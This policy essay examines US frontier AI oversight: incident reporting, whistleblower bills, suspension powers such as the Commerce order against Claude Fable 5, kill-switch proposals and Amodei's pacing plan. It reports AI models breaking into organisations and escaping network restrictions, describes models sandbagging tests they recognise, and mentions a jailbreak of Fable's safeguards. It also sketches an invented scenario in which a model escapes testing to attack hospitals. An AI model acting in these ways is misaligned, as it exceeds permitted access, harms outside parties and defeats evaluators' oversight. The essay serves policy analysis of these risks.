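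Existing laws contain parts of this idea. Developers in New York will have to file a statement about themselves, but not about each model. The European Union's duty to notify comes closer, because it applies to individual models and can begin before training ends. The timing matters because a register that began at release would have given officials no information about the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026, or about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company never released.

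### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | First notice to authorities or the public | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | At least 91 days for the earliest |
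| OpenAI system accesses Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, by OpenAI | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days from the start |
| OpenAI model in training gets past network restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, by OpenAI | At most 5 days |

Other cases include four disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's models, by Mascellino's count, and a testing incident that Meta disclosed. The quick notice in July came from the victim, not OpenAI.

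The 84 days in the Medicare case consist of two delays. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, if it had applied, would have shortened the second delay by 7 to 37 days. More than half of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew of the access, and no reporting deadline can shorten that part. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor alongside it, because a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report.

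Late reports also leave other developers without a warning. Anthropic's models were already breaking out of misconfigured tests in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed at once and told a federal office, the office could have urged every developer to check its test environments. This might not have helped OpenAI, whose mistakes may have been different, but INPO's warnings to nuclear operators worked this way and cost very little.

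The United States has no federal office with the authority to require such reports. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau has a mandate to collect them. He proposes a government coordinator that would pass each report to a group of specialists, for instance in biology or in loss of control, who would have agreed in advance how to respond. He argues that finding a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and that a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's before the second company has reviewed its own.

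On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask developers to share control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant action without instructions and compromises its operator's rules or security. This definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it is much wider than California's and would probably cover both the Medicare case and the Hugging Face attack.

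The definition still has a gap because, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it excludes actions caused by an outsider who tricks the agent with hidden instructions. A developer may need weeks to find out whether that happened, so it would be better to report an incident before classifying it.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the task force's reported charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

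Companies may hide near-misses if they expect fines for admitting them. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI companies could have a similar arrangement for near-misses, provided that it did not protect companies that switched off their monitoring or lied.

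### Employees who warn the government

Employees sometimes know about a danger that their company has not reported. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who tell federal officials, Congress or a superior about security weaknesses, or about substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An employee whose company punished her for reporting could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. She could win back her job with double the lost pay, and she could not sign these rights away in her contract.

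California's law protects only employees whose work involves serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would be better protected under the federal bill. Neither the law nor the bill would clearly protect an employee for talking to an outside evaluator such as METR. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators with a formal role at the company to the list of people whom staff may warn.

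Legal protection undoes some of the harm whistleblowers suffer but gives nobody a positive reason to speak. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their information produces, if these exceed a million dollars. At those rates, California's maximum fine for one violation would produce an award of at most 300,000 dollars. That is unlikely to tempt a researcher with valuable shares in her employer, so awards would be useful only if fines were much larger.

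### A board to investigate AI incidents

Someone who reports an incident may not know what caused it. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill by Republican Morgan Luttrell with a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It could not regulate or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It could open an investigation only if a majority of its members agreed, and it would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

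The model for such bodies is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It cannot regulate airlines either, and courts may not use its reports in suits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to stay silent. But it can compel people to testify and hand over records, and it is independent of the FAA, which it often criticises. A board inside CISA might have to conclude that guidance CISA helped write was inadequate.

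The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, so it had no statute protecting it, and it had no power to demand evidence. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

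The ROOT CAUSE Act would solve the second of these problems, because a president cannot alone abolish a board that Congress established. Requiring a majority vote is a weakness, since members could avoid an embarrassing case by not voting for it. Congress could instead require an investigation whenever a frontier model breaks into another organisation, which would have covered at least four victims by August 2026. The bill is also about cyber incidents, so it might not cover a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone.

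### Secrecy, leaks and dependence on companies

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts America's classified threshold with the European Union's public criteria. Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But this does not justify hiding which models the government has examined, how long it had them or whether it asked for changes. AISI published how often Astra attacked the wrong targets, but did not publish instructions for an attack.

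Information a government collects about frontier models may leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems would be a target. Officials can reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's own computers, so that the government never holds a copy of the weights. Hadfield's register would not require the weights. Some risk would remain, because a foreign intelligence service would value even a list of what each model can do.

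Dependence on goodwill is harder to remedy. Companies that give the government access voluntarily can limit or withdraw it. Mehta suggests, with purely illustrative weights, that an hour of testing a model from outside should count for a fifth of an hour with access to its full internals. On that scale, 500 hours of outside testing by a public institute would be equivalent to 100 hours with full internals. AISI's willingness to publish an unflattering result about Astra is encouraging, but it also needs access to OpenAI's next model. Mandatory pre-deployment review would end that dependence.

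Even with greater access, models that recognise a test may still mislead examiners. Mehta cites research from 2024 in which models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised, which could hide their abilities. A model might also seem more dangerous than it is, by attacking a simulated company more readily than a real one because the attack would harm nobody. Examiners can check for such differences by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that they also need to follow every step an agent takes, since one that books the right flight may have made a serious mistake on the way. Developers alone hold most logs of ordinary work, so a public institute would need a right to see them as well as the model.

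## Powers to correct, delay or stop a model

A public institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can tell the developer and the public. Neither the British nor the American institute has the legal power to make the developer fix the flaw, hold the model back or switch it off. The US government turned out to have such a power in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department.

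### From repair orders to training licences

The mildest power is to order a company to fix a named fault by a set date while the model stays in use. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would authorize such orders. An official might also tell a company to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers back to an earlier version. Users lose little, but such an order helps only if somebody knows what the fault is.

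A fixed waiting period requires less knowledge. The developer tells the government that a model is ready and then waits, perhaps for 30 days, before releasing it. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless the government sues. A mandatory review is stronger, because the developer must hand over the model for testing and may have to meet the examiners' conditions.

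Under an emergency shutdown power, an official can stop the model first, and the company can contest the decision afterwards. With a court injunction, the government must first persuade a judge, which protects the company from a careless or hostile official. A federal judge can still issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing from the company. An order issued that way lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company agrees to a longer period.

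The strongest power is requiring a licence to train, because the company cannot start building the model without permission. If officials are too overworked to act, a model under a 30-day waiting period can be released on day 31, but a model that needs a licence cannot be built. Requiring a licence therefore protects the public when the regulator is understaffed, but the developer bears the delay.

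In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a government could introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first notify it of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the tests they plan. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, much as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Auditors would check data centres for secret runs, and a company that refused to take part could not amass the advanced chips it needs.

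Belfield would decide which training runs need approval by how much computing power they use, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. But a licence is hard to grant sensibly before training, because the developer's safety argument and the regulator's approval both rest partly on guesswork. A regulator could reduce the guesswork by approving a run in stages, with tests before each new stage. Belfield also admits that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms let developers train frontier models with far less computing power.

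### How the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a related model that it controlled more tightly. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department told it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

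A public authority therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic carried it out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to users the next day.

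The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without it. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

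Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control who may use an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. People who use Fable over the internet receive its answers but not its weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

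Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model by collecting its answers in bulk, as Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing. But the export rules don't treat software as a controlled release just because an engineer could eventually reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

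### Other powers that governments have now

Sanctions law would be an even worse fit than export law, according to the Harvard Law Review. Sanctions law lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners in a national emergency, and the Treasury has used it to cut Russia off from some cloud services. But Congress has exempted "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

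The Pentagon can declare a company a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026. This threatens the company's government business but does not stop others from using its models. The courts have not settled the limits of this power. According to MeriTalk, a federal judge in California suspended the measures against Anthropic while the case continues, but an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

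Officials can also ask a developer to limit a model's release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. After what had just happened to Fable, OpenAI had good reason to agree. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a de facto licensing regime, although the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing in the order of 2 June.

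Outside the United States, the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Britain has no AI statute that grants such a power, but ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 against a threat of serious damage to human welfare. These regulations lapse within 30 days, and much sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them.

President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. That may be true for a model already on sale, at least until a court rejects the theory behind the Fable order. The claim is much less convincing for a model in training. An export order could deny Anthropic's foreign employees access to the weights, but American citizens could continue training the model. Rozenshtein warns that such an order might even exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the fault.

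### Five proposals for new powers

Members of Congress and Anthropic have made five proposals for clearer powers. Two are bills whose text is public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and MeriTalk summarises its terms. The other three proposals are less settled. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a Senate draft from September. Politico obtained Anthropic's own draft, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays its terms.

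A dash means that public accounts of the proposal give no detail.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown, hiding from monitors, or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | None for the order | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; appeals court within 60 days of the order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
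| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A "serious and immediate danger" | — | — | "Due process" | Civil penalties |
| Senate draft | The government considers a model unsafe | Federal government, with its exact powers undecided | — | Federal court | — |
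| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | 72 hours for evaluators to report the risk | Judge rules before any suspension | — |

The Kill Switch Act would make the largest developers keep the technical ability to shut down their models, which no federal law now requires. Its emergency power could be used only after an incident has occurred, so evidence of a coming disaster would not be enough. But the Act defines loss of control, one of the triggers, very widely. It includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so a coding assistant that wrongly decided to reorganise a customer's files might qualify. An emergency order must be proportionate, but the secretary initially decides whether it is.

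The fines would hurt a large developer but might not force it to obey. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $192 million a day, so defying an order would cost it about a tenth of its revenue. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which is probably the more effective threat.

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review under the June order compulsory and extend it beyond cyberattacks to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely with paperwork, but a dangerous model could be released because there were too few examiners to review it in time.

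The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to pass stricter laws. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their laws on certain risks, and would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), and by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

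### What Anthropic would gain from its own draft

The June order targeted Anthropic, whose draft bill would apparently rule out another order like it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the draft, Commerce could not stop a model by itself even after finding an imminent danger. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use at all.

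Anthropic's June policy framework named four dangers, according to Quartz (2026): biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The draft bill's power to stop a model covers only the first three. The reason may be innocent, since faster research seldom threatens 50 people imminently. But the omission also protects the use of AI to build better AI, which Anthropic's prospectus calls central to its business.

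The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and impose similar federal duties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge is a sensible protection, whoever proposes it. The danger threshold deserves more suspicion, because a company's lawyers could argue at length over whether a danger is "imminent" while the model is still running.

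### An invented attack on hospitals

Suppose a developer is using its own computers to test an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model breaks out of the test network and spends two days helping other copies of itself attack the networks of 40 hospitals. The hospitals turn ambulances away and cancel operations, at a cost of $150 million. Nobody has died yet. The developer says it has the problem under control and wants to continue the test.

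The damage meets the Kill Switch Act's threshold, but the Act excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the model escaped, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The developer would answer that the Act does not define "other structured testing" that way. The Act also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and this model is unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubts about whether the Act would cover the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

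The American AI Security Act would not help during the attack either, because its review begins when a developer prepares to release a model. The NSA could later insist on better safeguards before release. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the NSA might never examine it.

Anthropic's draft could apply to the model, since it apparently lets a judge suspend internal use as well as release. The government could act before the harm occurred, but it would have to show that a billion dollars in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, was foreseeable and imminent. Chaos at forty hospitals would make a strong case, but the case would weaken if the developer disconnected the model before the hearing, even if it planned to reconnect it a week later. An evaluator would also have up to 72 hours after finishing her assessment to report the danger, which might be too slow,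 so Commerce would need to hear from the hospitals directly.

The Kill Switch Act would fit this case if it excluded only harm that stays inside a simulation and covered every model a large developer runs, including those only the developer can use. A developer that tests carefully would lose nothing from either change.

### When an emergency order is worth its cost

An emergency order makes sense when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay. The following figures are all invented. Suppose a flaw in a released model might let criminals carry out an attack that costs $100 billion. Shutting the model down for 20 days would cost its users and developer $2 billion and allow a repair that halves the chance of the attack. If *p* is the probability of the attack without an order, the order is worth its cost when

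*p* × 0.5 × $100 billion > $2 billion,

which means when *p* is above 4 per cent.

The order costs $2 billion, so it is worth giving if the probability of harm is 5 per cent, when it prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, but not if the probability is 1 per cent, when it prevents only $500 million. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much. The official must also count only the harm that the order prevents. If criminals could do the same damage with another company's model, as Anthropic said about Fable, shutting down one model would achieve little.

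Larger disasters make the problem worse. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, the order is worth its cost whenever *p* is above 0.04 per cent. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.04 per cent from one ten times smaller, so an official could justify stopping almost any new model or none, depending on whether they worried about such disasters or thought them fanciful. The bills base the power on something easier to observe than a probability, such as an incident that has already happened or a model that is ready for release. As a result, the power may come too late or apply to the wrong models.

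A short order can be worthwhile when a long one isn't. If *p* is 2 per cent, the 20-day shutdown would prevent $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. Suppose instead that officials stop the model for three days, at $100 million a day, and testers can find out in that time whether the attack is coming. In 98 cases out of 100, the model returns on the fourth day. In the other two, it stays off for 17 more days, which costs another $1.7 billion. The average cost is $334 million ($300 million plus 2 per cent of $1.7 billion), and the order still prevents $1 billion of expected harm.

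Real tests are less reliable. If these testers missed half of the real dangers, the order would still be worthwhile, preventing $500 million of expected harm at an average cost of $317 million. The saving depends on having testers who can start on the first day, and the small American testing centre may struggle to provide them.

### Political abuse and the danger of having no power

Critics had reason to suspect that the Fable order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. According to Duncan (2026), a bipartisan group of House members asked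 the administration to explain the order and say whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment.

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that it was not worried about Anthropic alone. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that the controls on Anthropic's models had been a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But nobody can check whether officials applied a standard fairly if they never published it.

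A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to bargain. It might demand the surveillance tools that Anthropic refused to supply, and a company that had just lost 18 days of sales would find it harder to refuse again. Under the American AI Security Act, mandatory review would give the NSA early access to the country's best hacking models. Because the NSA hacks foreign networks, it might prefer to use a dangerous ability rather than report it. Congress could reduce these risks by giving the final decision to an agency that neither buys the models nor spies with them.

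Abuse of these powers could also make everyone less safe. If Amazon reported the flaw in Fable, as Rozenshtein's account suggests, the next partner to find a flaw may keep quiet to protect its investment. The suspension also renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI, according to the Congressional Research Service report that MeriTalk summarises.

Leaving the government without these powers is also dangerous, because it may be impossible to reverse a loss of control, or to recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. A mistaken suspension costs money, but the government can reverse it within days. Developers have so far stopped quickly after obvious failures, so the record contains no clear case of one that kept a dangerous model running against official advice. The nearest is Fable, if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to repair or withdraw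 it.

Refusing to pass a statute does not prevent the government from abusing its power over models already on sale. Commerce used its power over Fable without a statute written for the purpose, so there were no published criteria, no deadline and no prompt hearing. LawAI and Rozenshtein both conclude that Congress should set up a proper procedure, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair procedure.

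A good procedure would let an official immediately stop any frontier model, including one still in training, but only for a danger on a published list that applies to every developer. The official would give the company and Congress written reasons, and the order would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress, but orders under it have no end date. The law would also have to forbid the government from using an order to win concessions from a company on how the government may use its models.

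An administration could still avoid all these limits by sending another export letter. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by barring every other agency from acting, but then no other agency could step in if Commerce ignored a real danger. Congress could instead apply the same deadline and judicial review to any federal order that takes a frontier model out of use, whichever law the agency relies on.

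## Which steps come first, and who takes them

In 2027, Congress could write a fair procedure for stopping dangerous models, or it could first spend a few years collecting evidence about which models are dangerous. Early rules may lock in the wrong standards and burden newcomers more than established companies. But if Congress waits, a disaster may happen first, or AI companies may become too rich and useful to regulate.

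### Acting too early and acting too late

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

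The evidence dilemma is that a government can act too early or wait too long, but the two mistakes may not be equally harmful, and the dilemma may not apply equally to every measure. A duty to report incidents produces evidence, so waiting for evidence is a poor reason to postpone it. The dilemma has also weakened for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into another organisation. The evidence on biological weapons and permanent loss of control is still indirect, and the most convincing evidence would be the disaster itself.

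The British scholar David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

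Some of this entrenchment has already happened in AI. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing under contracts it mostly cannot cancel, and every business that reorganises its work around a model makes that model harder to withdraw. But Collingridge's dilemma does not prove that early rules are good. Rules also become entrenched, because companies that have paid to comply may defend them against newcomers. Early rules can also target the wrong problem, as regulating the dust raised by cars would not have prevented many road deaths. Collingridge advised choosing measures that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. LawAI's 2026 work on "radical optionality" similarly aims to keep policy flexible while nobody knows how AI will develop.

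An example with invented figures shows when a rule is worth adopting before the evidence is in. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year. There is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year; otherwise it prevents none. If Congress never reviews the rule, the rule loses $500 million a year on average (0.3 × $5 billion − $2 billion). Now suppose Congress learns from the reports companies file in the first year whether the danger is real, and repeals the rule if it isn't. The first year still loses $500 million on average, but each later year gains an average of $900 million (0.3 × $3 billion), for an average net gain of $3.1 billion over five years.

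If the same evidence would turn up anyway, Congress would do better to wait a year, avoiding the first loss and gaining $3.6 billion. In this example, acting early is worthwhile only if the rule produces evidence the government would not otherwise get and Congress would actually repeal the rule. The example assumes that any harm in the first year is no worse than in later years. If an irreversible disaster might happen that year, the case for acting early would be much stronger.

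### Four positions on timing

The Trump administration prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Developers know their models best and can change a safeguard in days, whereas Congress might take years to correct a bad definition in a law. Developers also paused training several times in 2026 without being legally required to. Rules might also cause the United States to lose its lead, since American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, by Amodei's estimate.

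The industry also makes an economic argument. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. By the group's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025. These laws cover many subjects, so the estimate is of little use in judging what safety duties for five or six frontier developers would cost. Self-policing also offers no remedy against a company that refuses to cooperate.

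Others would start with disclosure. Anthropic took this position in 2025, and Amodei explains the reasoning in another of his 2026 essays. Developers would publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators would use what they learned to write precise rules for the worst risks. Disclosure places a light burden on developers and doesn't require anyone to decide which danger matters most. If AI turned out to be safer than many people fear, Congress could repeal the requirement, and little would be wasted beyond the effort spent on paperwork.

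Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules. A supporter of disclosure could fairly reply that the evidence he was waiting for hardly exists yet, because the state laws let each company describe its tests in its own terms. That is a good reason to improve disclosure before setting, for example, a pass mark for tests of biological knowledge, but a weak reason to deny officials the power to stop a model that is already attacking hospitals.

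Supporters of binding standards now, such as Representative Josh Gottheimer, doubt that voluntary testing is enough. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. The best argument for this position is that a regulator takes time to set up. An agency has to hire people, write rules and probably defend them in court, so if Congress waits until the danger is undeniable, it may not have a working regulator until a year or two later. Some standards also need no new science. For example, a regulator could check whether a company monitors its training runs. Standards for what a model may be capable of are much harder to write, because they would rely on tests that a model can recognise.

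Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The case for a halt is strongest if a loss of control would be permanent and no test can reliably predict it, since a rule would then have to apply before anyone built the model. In an essay that Common Dreams quotes, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly argue that approving models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can tell what a model may later do.

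AI companies can now carry on as before whenever Congress fails to agree. Under the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, they could not continue until the agency existed, so they would have a strong reason to want it set up quickly. They might also want it to be weak, since the pause could end before the agency was competent.

The ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If any one of these were enough, the ban might already cover models on sale, because Anthropic uses Claude for much of its research. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by making sure the model failed one. An American ban would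 not bind foreign developers, so its supporters would need an agreement with China, much tighter control of advanced chips, or both.

### Amodei's five principles and their critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law that would set binding standards now and slow the industry without stopping it. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and Common Dreams summarise its five elements:

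1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the dangers of a powerful model before training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and audits.** Independent outsiders test models, and the government can block an unsafe one.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier developer to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
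5. **Pacing.** A company may not train or release more capable models until it meets safety standards that match their capabilities.

The speed limit is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A model that speeds up research shortens the time to the next model, which may speed up research even more. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants people to study each new model before it can influence the next. Anthropic's experimental rule sets a wait of only 14 days.

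Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. The figures depend on the model's assumptions about research that nobody has automated yet, but anyone proposing a more optimistic model would have to explain why developers could not keep using the previous system.

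Even four months could be useful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues while it delayed its next model. But four months is also a third to two-thirds of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. He therefore wants Congress to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and China's remote use of data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as bills he supports for this purpose.

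Some safety researchers think the plan would do too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that it would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says he opposes. Westover and Sheffield worry that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who distrusts Anthropic's lobbying, suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking the company to support it publicly.

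Critics in the industry think the plan would do too much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who says Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the regulator trustworthy, even though the regulator would hold a kill switch. Le Pogam also expects the large laboratories, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and shut others out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's earlier proposals would attract the same accusation.

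The objection about the regulator is good, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic has its own reasons to share it. Clear grounds for an order and a prompt hearing would reduce the danger. The objection about incumbents depends on the threshold. If the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California, a start-up with no sales doesn't need many lawyers. A challenger that grows past the threshold will need some, but it can afford them by then. The embedded evaluators and the waiting period would burden leading companies most, since they have the most to lose from a delay.

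### How the FRONTIER Act changed

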